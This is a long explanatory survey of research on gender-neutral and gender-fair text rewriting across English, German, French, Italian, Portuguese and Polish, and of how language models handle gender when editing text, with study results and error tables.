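A model can outperform the rules that produced its training data, probably because the rules' mistakes were scattered. When the parser failed on one sentence, the training data still contained many similar sentences that the rules had handled correctly, and the model learned the regular pattern from those.

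The error counts fit this explanation. Across the three test sets, the rules got subject-verb agreement wrong 36 times and the model 5 times. Parser errors made the rules choose the wrong pronoun 15 times, as in "They saw their run fast" for "He saw her run fast", and the model never did this. LanguageTool also made 11 corrections unrelated to gender in the Reddit sentences, such as changing "cause" to "because". The model made none, although its training pairs presumably contained many like them.

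Vanmassenhove and colleagues suggest that their model did better than the earlier one because more accurate rules gave it cleaner training pairs. The choice of text probably helped as well, since they both trained and tested on Reddit, while Sun and colleagues trained on Wikipedia and tested partly on social media. Their measure also ignores surplus spaces, and deleting such spaces accounted for four of the model's six errors on Reddit. (They could not obtain the earlier test set, so nobody has compared the two systems on the same sentences.)

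Such low word error rates can make the rules look better than they are. The rules' 0.52% rate on Reddit corresponds to 43 errors in 500 sentences, or about one faulty sentence in twelve if no sentence contains two errors.

Developers no longer need rules to produce training pairs for English. For the 2026 LT-EDI competition, Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan fine-tuned an existing language model on the organizers' training pairs. General models can follow a plain instruction. However, when GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, was tested for *GATE X-E* (2024), its most common error was making changes unrelated to the task.

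### When "they" could be several people

Sun and colleagues designed their system for sentences about one person, and they warn in their documentation against using it on other text. The pattern search only partly enforces this limit. It excludes sentences that mix "he" and "she", but it would keep "John told his brother that he had won". When a sentence mentions two people, neutral pronouns can remove information. "She told him that he had won" becomes "They told them that they had won", and the reader can no longer tell who won.

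Vanmassenhove and colleagues did not limit their system to sentences about one person, and the WinoBias sentences in their largest test set each mention two. One reads "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." After rewriting, "they" could mean the developer, the designer or both. The trained model's perfect score on this test means that it reproduced the linguist's wording, which can be ambiguous in the same way.

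Singular "they" can also make a sentence about one person unclear if the sentence contains a plural noun. In 2024, Bartl and Leavy's *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI* applied the NeuTral Rewriter to Wikipedia text, including a sentence about a fireman named Zachary who avoids commitments because of his parents' troubled relationship. The output reads "since their parents' relationship was marked by conflict, they are opposed to commitments", which could mean that the parents are opposed.

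Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested how well people and language models interpret "they". In the study, 73 people and more than 40 configurations of language models classified 174 uses of the word from Reddit as plural, singular for a specific person, or generic, as in "any expert worth their salt". The better half of the human annotators averaged 78.5% correct, and a majority vote reached 86.2%. The best language model, Kimi K3 with web search, reached 94.5%.

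The people had little difficulty with "they" for a specific person, which is the kind a rewriter usually produces. They erred most on generic "they", partly because the instructions counted "everyone" as plural. But Hartmann had left out truly ambiguous sentences, and the Reddit users had chosen "they" themselves. A writer who chooses "they" can rephrase the sentence if it becomes unclear, while these rewriters insert the pronoun and leave the rest as it is.

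They also process one sentence at a time, so they cannot check who was introduced in an earlier sentence. Vanmassenhove and colleagues planned to let users rewrite one chosen person's pronouns without changing anyone else's.

### Neopronouns and guessing

Neither system produces neopronouns, newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze" that some non-binary people use. Neopronouns are grammatically easier to substitute than "they" because they take singular verbs ("xe grows"), but a program still has to work out which form replaces "her". *NL-Augmenter* (2021), a collection of programs for altering text, includes a gender-neutral rewriter based on the rules of Sun and colleagues and a separate program that substitutes neopronouns.

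Sun and colleagues write that language models should learn to use such forms as they emerge, but do not call any one form correct. They rule out future work on systems that infer a person's pronouns when nobody has supplied them. A system that guesses from a name will misgender some people. Using "they" for somebody whose pronouns are unknown avoids the guess.

Sun and colleagues want people to be able to choose how software refers to them, but their system has no record of anyone's wishes. It would change "she" to "they" even for a woman who has asked to be called "she". To meet that goal, whoever runs the rewriter has to ask people first.

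### Neutralizing the text that models learn from

A rewriter can also change other models' training text. Zmigrod and colleagues had added gender-swapped copies of sentences to such text, and Vanmassenhove and colleagues suggested using neutral text instead.

Bartl and Leavy applied the rule-based version of the NeuTral Rewriter to a corpus of about 250 million tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) from websites, news and Wikipedia. They chose this version because the trained one, despite its low error rates on short test sentences, often turned email addresses, digits and rare words in the corpus into unintelligible text.

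They trained Word2Vec, an older method of producing word embeddings, on the original and the neutralized text. For comparison, they also applied hard debiasing, which removes the direction most associated with gender, to the original embeddings. In the first three rows of the table, a higher score means a stronger stereotype. The last two rows show how accurately a program could separate the words that leaned most strongly male in the original embeddings from those that leaned most strongly female.

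| Measure | Original text | Neutralized text | Hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with careers, women with family | 1.28 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Men and women with stereotyped professions | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Men with computer science, women with childcare | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Words separated by automatic grouping | 66% | 64% | 93% |
| Words separated by a trained classifier | 98% | 96% | 100% |

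Neutral text lowered the scores on all five of Bartl and Leavy's stereotype tests, by 5% to 22%. But when the scores were adjusted for how much they vary between words, the associations of men with math and with science became stronger. Bartl and Leavy argue that neutral text has a more comprehensive effect than hard debiasing, which left gender easier to recover. Neutral text did better than hard debiasing on the last two measures, but it was only two percentage points better than doing nothing.

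The neutralized corpus also left the model with no embeddings for "he" and "she". Bartl and Leavy accepted this for an experiment and suggested that future work could replace only some of the pronouns.

Neopronouns are rare in ordinary text, so researchers have taught them to models by replacing some of the pronouns in training text. *Tokenization Matters* (2023) replaced between 10% and 50% of the gendered pronouns in 462,345 Wikipedia biographies with neopronouns. *Back to the Future* (2022) replaced "he" and "she" with forms of "xe" in text used to fine-tune the language model RoBERTa. The newer models tested in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) still had trouble with neopronouns. Most were best at continuing to use "he" or "she", worse with "they" and worst with neopronouns, which they often replaced with a more familiar pronoun.

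### Fine-tuning on neutral text

In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) tested whether a small amount of neutral text can change a model already trained on ordinary text. They searched 200 million tokens of web text for nouns with gendered beginnings or endings, such as "man-" or "-girl". "Spokesman" occurred 44,004 times and "spokeswoman" 14,044 times. They wrote one neutral alternative for each noun, such as "assassin" for "hitman" and "crush" for "man-crush". The resulting list has 692 pairs including plurals, compared with 91 in the NeuTral Rewriter's list.

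They then fine-tuned GPT-2, RoBERTa and PHI-1.5, a small Microsoft model from 2023, on about 514,000 tokens of edited text. One version of the text had neutral nouns, and the other had neutral nouns and pronouns. They tested each model after one and three passes through each version.

CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence in a pair, so 50% means no preference. In the best of four settings for each model, the score fell from 56.9% to 54.2% for GPT-2, from 55.7% to 50.8% for PHI-1.5 and from 60.2% to 50.2% for RoBERTa. But on RedditBias, a similar test built from Reddit comments, PHI-1.5 became more biased in all four settings. Bartl and Leavy conclude that the right method depends on the model, and they describe the results as a tendency toward less stereotyping.

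Even that is uncertain, because they did not fine-tune any model on the unedited version of the same text, so some of the change may have come from the additional training and not from the neutral wording. They also replaced nouns without regard to context, which may have produced ungrammatical sentences, and they did not check whether the models' general language ability suffered.

### Pairs written by people

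Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, fine-tuned BART instead of using rules. Over five months, 524 crowdworkers wrote the 98,583 training pairs, in which the second text changes a person's gender, race or age. Gender accounts for 70% of the pairs, and its options are man, woman, and non-binary or unspecified.

The user gives the resulting rewriter a text, one word in it and a target, and the rewriter changes that word and the other words that refer to the same person. Unlike the rewriters of 2021, it can change the words for one person and leave those for others alone. It also handles "her" better than AugLy, a rule-based program. From "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek", AugLy produced "him friends cheek", while the trained rewriter correctly wrote "his". Measured against human rewrites, the trained model scored a BLEU of 86.7, AugLy 80.6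 and TextFlint, another rule-based program, 72.3.

Qian and colleagues then rewrote the 160 gigabytes of text RoBERTa was trained on. In each passage the program chose one demographic word and a new target at random. They trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the rewritten text and compared it with RoBERTa.

| Measure | RoBERTa | FairBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias in sentence templates (lower is better) | 40.6% | 35.7% |
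| Age bias in sentence templates (lower is better) | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (50% is best) | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| CrowS-Pairs, race (50% is best) | 53.9% | 57.6% |
| Average score on six language tasks (higher is better) | 84.29 | 84.65 |

Gender bias fell on both tests, and FairBERTa performed about as well as RoBERTa on ordinary language tasks. The results for race and age were mixed. Qian and colleagues note that different bias tests often disagree, and they warn users not to assume the model is fair because of its name.

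The rewriting also changes facts. A passage about Queen Victoria became one about King Victor, who never existed. In another text, an eleven-year-old who rivals "most boys my age" became a twenty-year-old who rivals "most men my age". Qian and colleagues accept such changes in training data for research, but warn that the method may be unsuitable for tasks such as detecting misinformation. It would also be a poor way to prepare text meant to teach a model history.

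### Later evidence from retraining

The best evidence that rewriting training text reduces bias comes from *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with OLMo 2, an open model for which they had both the training data and saved copies from different stages of training. They took an early copy and rewrote the next portion of its training text, swapping the pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. They then trained the model on that portion and compared the result with a copy trained on the original text.

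The experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues provides the comparison that Bartl and Leavy's fine-tuning study lacked. They measured bias as how much more accurately a model identified whom a pronoun referred to when the answer fit a stereotype. This gap shrank in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for both male-dominated and female-dominated professions. The researchers swapped "he" and "she" but did not use "they". They also retrained the models for only 150 to 500 steps, early in training, so the effect might fade in a finished model.

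Parihar, Parde and colleagues argue in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) that plain word swapping can damage a model's general language ability because the swapped sentences don't resemble natural text. They have Llama 3 rephrase each swapped sentence with more context, then discard the results that the model being trained is most uncertain about. Across five small models, they report less bias without a loss of language ability. FairBERTa may have avoided the damage because its rewriter had learned from natural sentences written by people.

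## Gender-fair and gender-neutral rewriting beyond English, 2021 to 2025

Rewriting systems for English could rely on singular "they" and a short list of pronouns and nouns that covers most words marking a person's gender. Vanmassenhove and colleagues wrote that their method could in theory work for other languages, but that few of those languages have settled gender-neutral pronouns and word endings.

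In languages such as German, Spanish and Polish, a rewriting program also has to determine whether a noun refers to a person, because nouns for things have grammatical gender too. The German *Leiter* can mean "leader" or "ladder", and it needs rewriting only when it means "leader". Programs that rewrite English rarely need to do this, since "she" and "fireman" almost always refer to people.

*Generating Gender Augmented Data for NLP* (Jain, Popović and colleagues, 2021) applied the English method of training on rule-made pairs to Spanish. The resulting model did not distinguish people from objects, according to *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* (Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues, 2023). Like the Arabic systems, the Spanish model also treated gender as only masculine or feminine.

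### Starting from text that is already gender-fair

Amrhein and colleagues worked on German, where many writers join the masculine and feminine endings with a star, colon or underscore. *Studenten*, which can mean male students or students in general, becomes *Student:innen*. These forms are gender-fair in the strict sense because they mark all genders instead of none.

Amrhein and colleagues compare three ways of creating the missing side of each training pair:

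| Method | Real side | How the other side is made | Where mistakes end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Gendered text | Rules write a gender-fair version | In the sentences the model learns to write |
| Backward | Gender-fair text | Reversed rules write a gendered version | In the model's input |
| Round-trip | Gender-fair text | A translation program translates it into another language and back | In the model's input |

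The earlier English systems used the forward method. Earlier research on machine translation had found that mistakes in the sentences a model learns to write do more damage than mistakes in its input, which favors the other two methods.

Working backward also avoids the ladder problem. *Leiter:in* always refers to a person, never a ladder, so a reversed rule can change it to *Leiter* without having to recognize people.

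Amrhein and colleagues first tested the backward method in English, where forward rules already work well, to check that it was no worse. They combined the rules of the two earlier English systems, reversed them, and trained one model with the forward rules and one with the reversed rules, each starting from 5 million web sentences. The table gives word error rates.

| Test set | Unchanged | Vanmassenhove and colleagues | Forward | Backward |
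|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | 14.03% | 0.43% | 0.30% | 0.24% |
| Reddit | 10.85% | 0.75% | 0.46% | 0.40% |
| WinoBias+ | 8.70% | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.04% |

The NeuTral Rewriter does worse here than in its own paper, partly because Amrhein and colleagues removed grammar corrections unrelated to gender from the reference sentences. On the gendered sentences from Sun and colleagues, the forward model got 0.42% and the backward model 0.43%. The backward method is therefore as good as the forward one in English, but not clearly better.

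### German by way of English

Even rules for turning gender-fair German into masculine forms would take expert knowledge to write, so Amrhein and colleagues used machine translation instead. They searched a large web corpus for German sentences with at least one gender-fair form, translated these into English, where a word like "student" has no gender, and translated the result back. In a sample of 100 sentences, about 90% of the gender-fair forms came back as masculine. Because of this well-known bias in translation programs, the method produced 8.8 million training pairs.

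The raw pairs had three weaknesses, and Amrhein and colleagues found a remedy for each:

- Translation changed other words too. One sentence said that every encounter with a pupil is different and that the families differ as well. It came back saying that the families differ *because* every encounter does. A program therefore took only the masculine forms from the translation and put them into the original sentence.
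- Singular forms were rare, so a German language model wrote more sentences containing them.
- Feminine inputs were rare, so the researchers trained the translation model to follow a gender tag. With the feminine tag, the share of masculine forms fell to 36%.

The rewriter was tested on 1,200 sentences from 1990s German newspapers and compared with a rule-based system by Diesner-Mayer and Seidel (2022). That system needs a grammatical parser, a database of word forms, and a program that identifies which words refer to the same person.

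| Version | All gendered sentences | Masculine input | Feminine input | Plural | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20.56% | 19.07% | 22.05% | 15.98% | 24.06% |
| Rule-based system | 15.01% | 7.81% | 22.22% | 10.39% | 18.55% |
| Trained on raw pairs | 17.95% | 16.13% | 19.76% | 11.04% | 23.22% |
| Trained with all three remedies | 13.18% | 13.33% | 13.03% | 4.67% | 19.69% |

The trained model has the best overall score, but this depends on the test's mix of masculine and feminine forms. The rules handle masculine forms much better than the model does but don't cover feminine ones. Amrhein and colleagues balanced the two forms in the test because masculine forms dominate the newspaper articles. By their figures, the rules would make fewer errors than the model on any text in which less than about 38% of the gendered forms are feminine, which probably includes most ordinary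 news.

Singular forms remained difficult for both systems. German articles and adjectives are the same for all genders in the plural, so often only the noun changes, but in the singular they change too. Some singular test sentences were about real people, and the answer counted as correct replaced the gendered form with one for all genders. Amrhein and colleagues defend this because the input may misgender someone, for example if a translation program produced it. As in English, the result is still wrong for a woman who wants the feminine form, here *Leiterin*.

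### The study with 294 readers

An error rate of 13% is far above the English figures, so Amrhein and colleagues asked readers whether output with this many errors was still an improvement. They recruited 294 volunteers (141 women, 82 non-binary people, 55 men and 16 others) through the newsletters and social media channels of groups that oppose gender discrimination.

Each volunteer read six paragraphs about people of unknown gender or a non-binary person. Each paragraph was the original, the model's rewrite or a rewrite by one of the researchers, and the volunteers did not know which. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the text was gender-fair. The originals averaged 1.79, the model's rewrites 2.93 and the human rewrites 3.98. The model's version scored higher than the original for all six paragraphs, but its average was slightly below the middle of the scale.

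Afterward, 201 of the volunteers (68%) disagreed that they would rather read an error-free text in ordinary gendered language than a gender-fair one with errors, while 51 agreed. Amrhein and colleagues conclude that users prefer errors over bias. That holds for the people they recruited, who are likely users of such a tool, but they acknowledge that it may not hold for German speakers in general. The volunteers rated only fairness, not grammar, readability or meaning, and they did not choose between two versions of the same paragraph.

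### French: naming the group

French writers can avoid the masculine plural by using a collective noun. "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal" ("Avid readers fund the newspaper") becomes "Le lectorat assidu finance le journal", with "readership" in place of "readers". *Lectorat* is grammatically masculine, but this does not indicate the readers' gender. The article, adjective and verb all become singular to match it.

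Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *GeNRe*, built a rewriter around a dictionary of 315 such nouns. The dictionary lists only nouns that name people, so it also serves to identify them. Their rule-based system replaces the noun, finds the words that depend on it and changes their forms. They used its output, in the forward direction, to fine-tune two small translation-style models, T5 and M2M100. They also tried Claude 3 Opus, a general language model that Anthropic released in 2024, with three instructions. They tested on 500 sentences they had rewritten by hand, and the table gives word error rates.

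| System | Wikipedia | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.61% | 12.45% |
| Rules | 4.03% | 3.81% |
| T5, fine-tuned | 6.73% | 4.26% |
| M2M100, fine-tuned | 6.57% | 4.25% |
| Claude, told to use collective nouns | 13.87% | 10.71% |
| Claude, given the noun from the dictionary | 4.70% | 4.20% |
| Claude, correcting the rules' output | 11.28% | 8.99% |

The trained models did worse than the rules that had produced their training data, as in the study by Sun and colleagues. When given the right noun, Claude nearly matched the rules on word error rate and scored slightly higher on BLEU. Without the noun, its rewrites of the Wikipedia sentences were further from the references than the original sentences were. Part of that gap arises because the test has one reference per sentence and counts any other neutral wording as an error.

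Some of Claude's mistakes were real, though. It changed a king's debt to the merchants of Lübeck into a debt to "le négoce" ("trade" or "business"). When asked to correct the rules' output, it sometimes undid the neutral wording, turning "la rébellion cachée" ("the hidden rebellion") back into "les rebelles cachés", the masculine plural for "hidden rebels".

Using a collective noun also changes who acts. In one sentence, the Nigerian army regrets the loss of an armored vehicle destroyed by Nigerian soldiers. In the rule-based version, the Nigerian army destroyed the vehicle, so an act by some soldiers becomes an act of the whole institution. *Soldats* ("soldiers") can become "army", "battalion", "infantry" or "regiment", which are not synonyms.

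The method works only for plurals. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) gives "le personnel enseignant" ("the teaching staff") as a neutral version of "teacher", but notes that it implies several people and is suitable only when "teacher" is meant generically. Doyen and Todirascu add that French speakers use only a small part of the dictionary in everyday language.

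### Italian: a new letter or new wording

Italian writers can avoid gender by replacing a gendered ending with the schwa, "ə", so that *il professore* and *la professoressa* both become "lə professorə". They can also reword with existing vocabulary, as in *il corpo docente* ("the teaching body"). *GFG* (Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024) sets up the Gender-Fair Generation challenge, which tests both strategies. The paper calls both "gender-fair", although they hide gender and are therefore gender-neutral in the stricter sense.

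*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four open models. The largest, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.73 on rewriting with the schwa. When it used established wording, a classifier judged 61% of its rewrites of university documents and 54% of its rewrites of European Parliament sentences to be neutral. The three smaller models scored between 0.45 and 0.54 with the schwa and between 18% and 53% with established wording.

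The researchers read a sample of Llama's output and found many errors with the schwa, although it looks easier. In 29% of the schwa rewrites, the model had added the letter to words that were already neutral or didn't refer to people, such as the article before *opzione* ("option"). In another 28%, the schwa was in the right place but the word had the wrong form.

Among Llama's rewrites with established wording, 26.5% were unchanged and 21% had lost information. For example, *ricercatori* ("researchers") became "people who work". Llama's most common device was the word *persona* ("person"), and 61% of its rewordings had appeared in the prompt's examples.

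A stronger model did much better in *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025), which tested only established wording, on 750 sentences from the European Parliament. One example is "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati" ("All the senators have been informed"), in which every word except *sono* is marked as masculine plural. A neutral version, "Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione" ("Every member of the Senate has received the information"), changes nearly the whole sentence.

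OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) neutralized up to 89% of the sentences, as judged by another OpenAI model. Its rewrites had a BERTScore of 93.2 against the input, almost the same as the 93.3 for professional translators' rewrites. Open models neutralized far fewer sentences, and several had high BERTScores because they had barely changed the text.

Piergentili and colleagues also fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 163,000 artificial pairs and found that neutrality conflicted with preserving meaning. Four of the six neutralized more sentences than the best prompted open model, but their outputs drifted further from the original meaning. When the researchers trained only on the half of the pairs with the highest BERTScore, meaning scores recovered, but the gains in neutrality shrank, and two models became worse at neutralizing than they were before any training. Comparison with a second similarity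 measure suggested that these models had partly learned to optimize for BERTScore.

Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño (2025), in *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations*, studied non-binary forms in Italian. Small encoder-decoder models did well after fine-tuning on relatively little data, while prompted models needed examples in the prompt.

Savoldi, Negri and colleagues found in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) that models translating from English into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek could recognize when neutral wording was appropriate but could not produce it consistently.

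### Portuguese and Polish

Veloso, Coheur and Ribeiro (2023), in *A Rewriting Approach for Gender Inclusivity in Portuguese*, used the forward method. They wrote rules, fine-tuned large multilingual translation models on the rules' output, and tested both on 500 hand-annotated sentences. The target forms included neopronouns. As Doyen and Todirascu report, their trained models did worse than the rules, so the improvement that Vanmassenhove and colleagues saw in English did not appear in Portuguese or French.

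In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) used human-written training pairs for Polish. Two annotators rewrote texts such as laws and news, and a third reviewed the result. Wróblewska and Żuk call the rewrites "gender-inclusive", which mostly means that they name both women and men. Polish marks gender on past-tense verbs as well as nouns, so "they walked" becomes *szli i szły*, with a masculine and a feminine verb. Neutral phrases and feminine job titles make up about 22% of the changes.

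Wróblewska and Żuk then used instruction tuning, training a model on instructions paired with the desired responses. Each of their 23,532 training examples combined a request, a conventional text and its inclusive version. A scoring program expanded every abbreviation so that different ways of naming both genders counted equally, then compared the model's changes with the annotators'.

| Bielik-11B, a Polish language model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
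|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| With examples in the prompt | 1.20 | 5.10 | 1.94 |
| With detailed guidelines in English | 1.73 | 15.34 | 3.11 |
| After instruction tuning | 72.68 | 65.09 | 68.68 |

These scores run from 0 to 100, so the untrained model almost never made the right change, even with guidelines. Its BLEU of 39 suggests that it rewrote much of the text for other reasons. The tuned model reached a BLEU of 95 but still missed about a third of the required changes. Its accuracy on a general Polish knowledge test fell only from 56.6% to 55.7%. Adding the guidelines to the tuned model's prompt lowered its F1 to 59.0.

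### The dispute over new endings

Frenda and colleagues illustrate the Italian strategies with the phrase "the professors", which makes their costs easy to compare.

| Wording | Words | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *i professori* | 2 | Masculine |
| *lə professorə* | 2 | Unfamiliar letter that some readers find hard to read |
| *il corpo docente* ("the teaching body") | 3 | Names a group, so it can't refer to one professor |
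| *coloro che insegnano* ("those who teach") | 3 | Includes teachers who aren't professors |
| *i professori e le professoresse* | 5 | Longer, and names only men and women |
| *i professori, lə professorə e le professoresse* | 7 | Longest, and still uses the schwa |

The schwa is the shortest and most disputed way to include everyone. Piergentili and colleagues report that Italians use such forms mostly in informal settings and online LGBTQIA+ communities, and generally do not accept them in formal writing. Doyen and Todirascu cite research at Parisian universities to argue that French speakers find neutral wording less contentious because it does not change how words are spelled. But they also cite two studies from 2023 in which neutral wording seemed less effective at countering the male images that masculine plurals evoke. If this also holds for collective nouns, which neither study tested,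 the least controversial strategy may also be the least effective at making readers think of women.

Another objection is that the schwa makes reading harder for people with dyslexia or visual impairments, as Frenda and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that each user could choose the ending that their screen reader, a program that reads text aloud, handles best. This would work for a rewriter on the reader's own device, but not for a university that publishes one version for everybody. Amrhein and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Friedrich and Heise as evidence that gender-fair language does not make texts harder to understand, but a result about general comprehension does not resolve the objection about screen readers.

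Wróblewska and Żuk left non-binary forms out of their data because Polish has no standard ones yet, though they chose a notation with room for a third ending. Their model therefore names women and men more consistently than ordinary Polish does, but has no forms for non-binary people.

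## How general language models handle gender when revising text, 2023 to 2026

Developers trained the Polish model, like most earlier rewriters, for one kind of edit. People use general language models for every kind of editing, and any edit can change gender. A user who asks for neutral pronouns may get them, with or without other changes, and will probably check them. But a request for only a funnier version of an email can also change the social worker in it to "she", and that user has little reason to check the pronouns.

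### When the user asks for neutral wording

The most detailed test of such a request comes from machine translation. Turkish, Persian, Finnish and Hungarian each have one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so a program translating from them into English has to choose a gender. For *GATE X-E*, researchers at Microsoft collected 1,259 to 1,832 sentences per language. Native speakers of each language then wrote feminine, masculine and neutral English versions wherever the original allowed them.

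Sentences are easy to rewrite when only their pronouns show gender. Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English*, the first version of the same paper, explain that a program can rewrite such sentences without looking at the source text. The pronouns in the source text have no gender, so the translator must have added every "he" and "she", and the program may change all of them.

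This shortcut fails with some nouns. "He asked his sister if she would visit" can translate a Turkish sentence with *kardeş* (brother or sister) or one with *kız kardeş* (sister only). With *kardeş*, both people could be of any gender, so there are nine correct versions. With *kız kardeş*, only "he" and "his" may change, so there are three.

The researchers compared GPT-3.5 Turbo on the pronoun sentences with the rules Sun and colleagues published in 2021. The researchers instructed the model to change all gendered pronouns to singular "they" and nothing else. A longer prompt added five examples.

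| Original language | Exact match: rules | Exact match: instruction only | Exact match: five examples | Word error rate: rules | Word error rate: five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 96.16% | 97.24% | 98.90% | 0.53% | 0.44% |
| Hungarian | 96.14% | 96.58% | 97.00% | 0.53% | 1.20% |
| Finnish | 95.24% | 94.80% | 96.77% | 0.62% | 1.54% |
| Persian | 94.43% | 95.59% | 97.84% | 0.65% | 1.01% |

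When given examples, the model got more sentences exactly right than the rules did in all four languages, but its word error rate was higher in three of them because the sentences it got wrong contained more errors. A reply that replaces the whole sentence gets every word wrong, whereas missing a verb adds only one error.

Given only the instruction, the model made 169 errors. In 79 of them it had changed something unrelated to gender, and in 41 it answered "none", as if the sentence needed no change. It gave this answer to "He has no capacity to be a teacher". Only 49 errors involved the wrong pronoun or verb form. The five examples cut those 49 to 16, but 42 wrong refusals and 56 unrelated edits remained. (The paper's totals for the longer prompt don't quite match its own counts, so these last figures are approximate.)

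Some of the unrelated edits were harmless, such as changing "got injured" to "gotten injured". Others changed the content. The model replaced the name Jim with "they", and it changed "your House", in a speech to a parliament, to "their House". It also shortened the opening of a sentence from "In this respect I believe that" to "In this respect", which turned the speaker's opinion into a plain statement.

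A program could then produce the feminine and masculine versions without using the model again, by looking up each neutral pronoun's gendered form in a table. This worked for 98.4% to 99.5% of sentences.

For sentences with gendered nouns, the researchers used GPT-4, a larger OpenAI model, and showed it the original as well. They prompted it to list the people mentioned, find the words for them in the original, decide whether those words showed gender, and only then rewrite. GPT-4 matched the reference on 92% to 99% of the pronoun sentences but usually on only 50% to 80% of those with gendered nouns. Some of the mismatches were acceptable alternatives, but a native speaker who reviewed the errors in the Turkish set found that more than half were gendered nouns the model should have changed and didn't.

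GPT-4 also used gender-neutral wording for people whose gender the original stated. For example, it wrote "the man has something under their coat" where "his" was correct. Of the sentences that needed no change, it left 80% to 89% alone in three languages but only about 54% in Persian.

These results are now out of date. A current model would probably solve the pronoun sentences, which GPT-4 had nearly solved, but published scores for 2026 models on the noun sentences are hard to find. Researchers already treat neutral rewriting in English as routine work for a model. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, for instance, used Llama 3.3 to write the neutral sentences for a dataset of 4,176. Models still have trouble with languages that have more grammatical agreement. *MORPHOGEN* reports "significant gaps" in how models switch a speaker's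 gender, but the largest model it tested has 70 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

### Role nouns in ordinary revision

Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs’ revisions*, studied revision requests that don't mention neutral wording. They took 527 sentences from the "About Me" pages of personal websites, each containing a role noun from one of 50 three-word sets, such as "firefighter", "firewoman" and "fireman". They made three versions of each sentence, one per form, and asked a model to revise each version for a friend.

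The opening line of the request indicated the gender of the friend writing the page with the word "her", the phrase "who uses she/her pronouns" or the phrase "who is a woman". With equivalents for "he" and "they", there were nine openings and 14,229 prompts in all. Each prompt went to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral Nemo, all released in 2024.

All four models replaced gendered nouns more often than neutral ones, usually with the neutral form or with a phrase such as "outdoor enthusiast". When the friend was nonbinary or used "they", the replacement was nearly always neutral. When the noun clashed with the friend's gender, as with "fireman" for a woman, the models sometimes chose the neutral noun and sometimes the matching gendered one.

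The prompt's opening line had a large effect on the revisions. In one pair of prompts that differed only in this line, a model kept "fireman" when the friend's pronouns merely appeared in the sentence but changed it to "firefighter" when the prompt declared the same pronouns. According to the paper's regression coefficients, declaring pronouns multiplied the odds of replacing a role noun by about 11 for GPT-4o and about 2.6 for the other three models. Explicitly stating gender also produced more gendered nouns, so not all of the changes were toward neutral wording.

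**Stereotypes.** To measure whether a sentence sounded stereotypically male or female, Watson and colleagues added "I am a" to its neutral version and compared the probabilities Llama 3.1 gave to "woman", "man" and "person" as the next word. They expected models to keep nouns that fit the stereotype and replace those that didn't. The models were more likely to replace feminine nouns in masculine-sounding sentences, but not masculine nouns in feminine-sounding ones, perhaps because English long used words like "chairman" for everybody and the models learned from that text. Three of the four models also replaced gendered nouns more readily in sentences not strongly associated with either gender.

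The models also generated reasons for their edits, and these reasons depended on the word being removed. For cases where a model replaced the role noun with another neutral phrase, the table shows how often the explanation used words from each theme.

| Theme in the explanation | A gendered noun removed | A neutral noun removed |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 29% | 6% |
| Modern | 11% | 5% |
| Professional | 10% | 12% |
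| Standard | 6% | 11% |
| Natural | 4% | 8% |

A user who writes "outdoorsman" may read in the model's explanation that a neutral phrase is more inclusive, while a user who writes "outdoorsperson" may read that the word sounds unnatural. Watson and colleagues worry that the second comment discourages people from adopting the neutral form. Users see these explanations, though they are weak evidence of why the model made the edit.

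When models replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones, their explanations mentioned inclusiveness 58% of the time if the prompt described a nonbinary person, 48% for a woman and 38% for a man. Campaigners for neutral language have long complained about this pattern in people, because "chairperson" is no longer neutral if it is a courtesy for women and nonbinary people while men are still called "chairmen".

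### Gender added to a joke or a news report

*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) looked at how models handle a person's gender when they rewrite a whole message. The Apple researchers had 100 English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States write 640 texts, averaging 66 words. Each text is about one person, identified by a name, an occupation, a title or a family relationship, and refers to that person with "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun.

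In April 2025, researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each text twice, once in a journalistic style and once in a more humorous one. Another language model then identified the pronouns in each output, and the researchers checked its answers by hand. They counted an output as misgendering if it changed the person's gender and as gendering if it added a "he" or "she" that the input didn't have. They always accepted outputs that dropped the pronouns or used "they."

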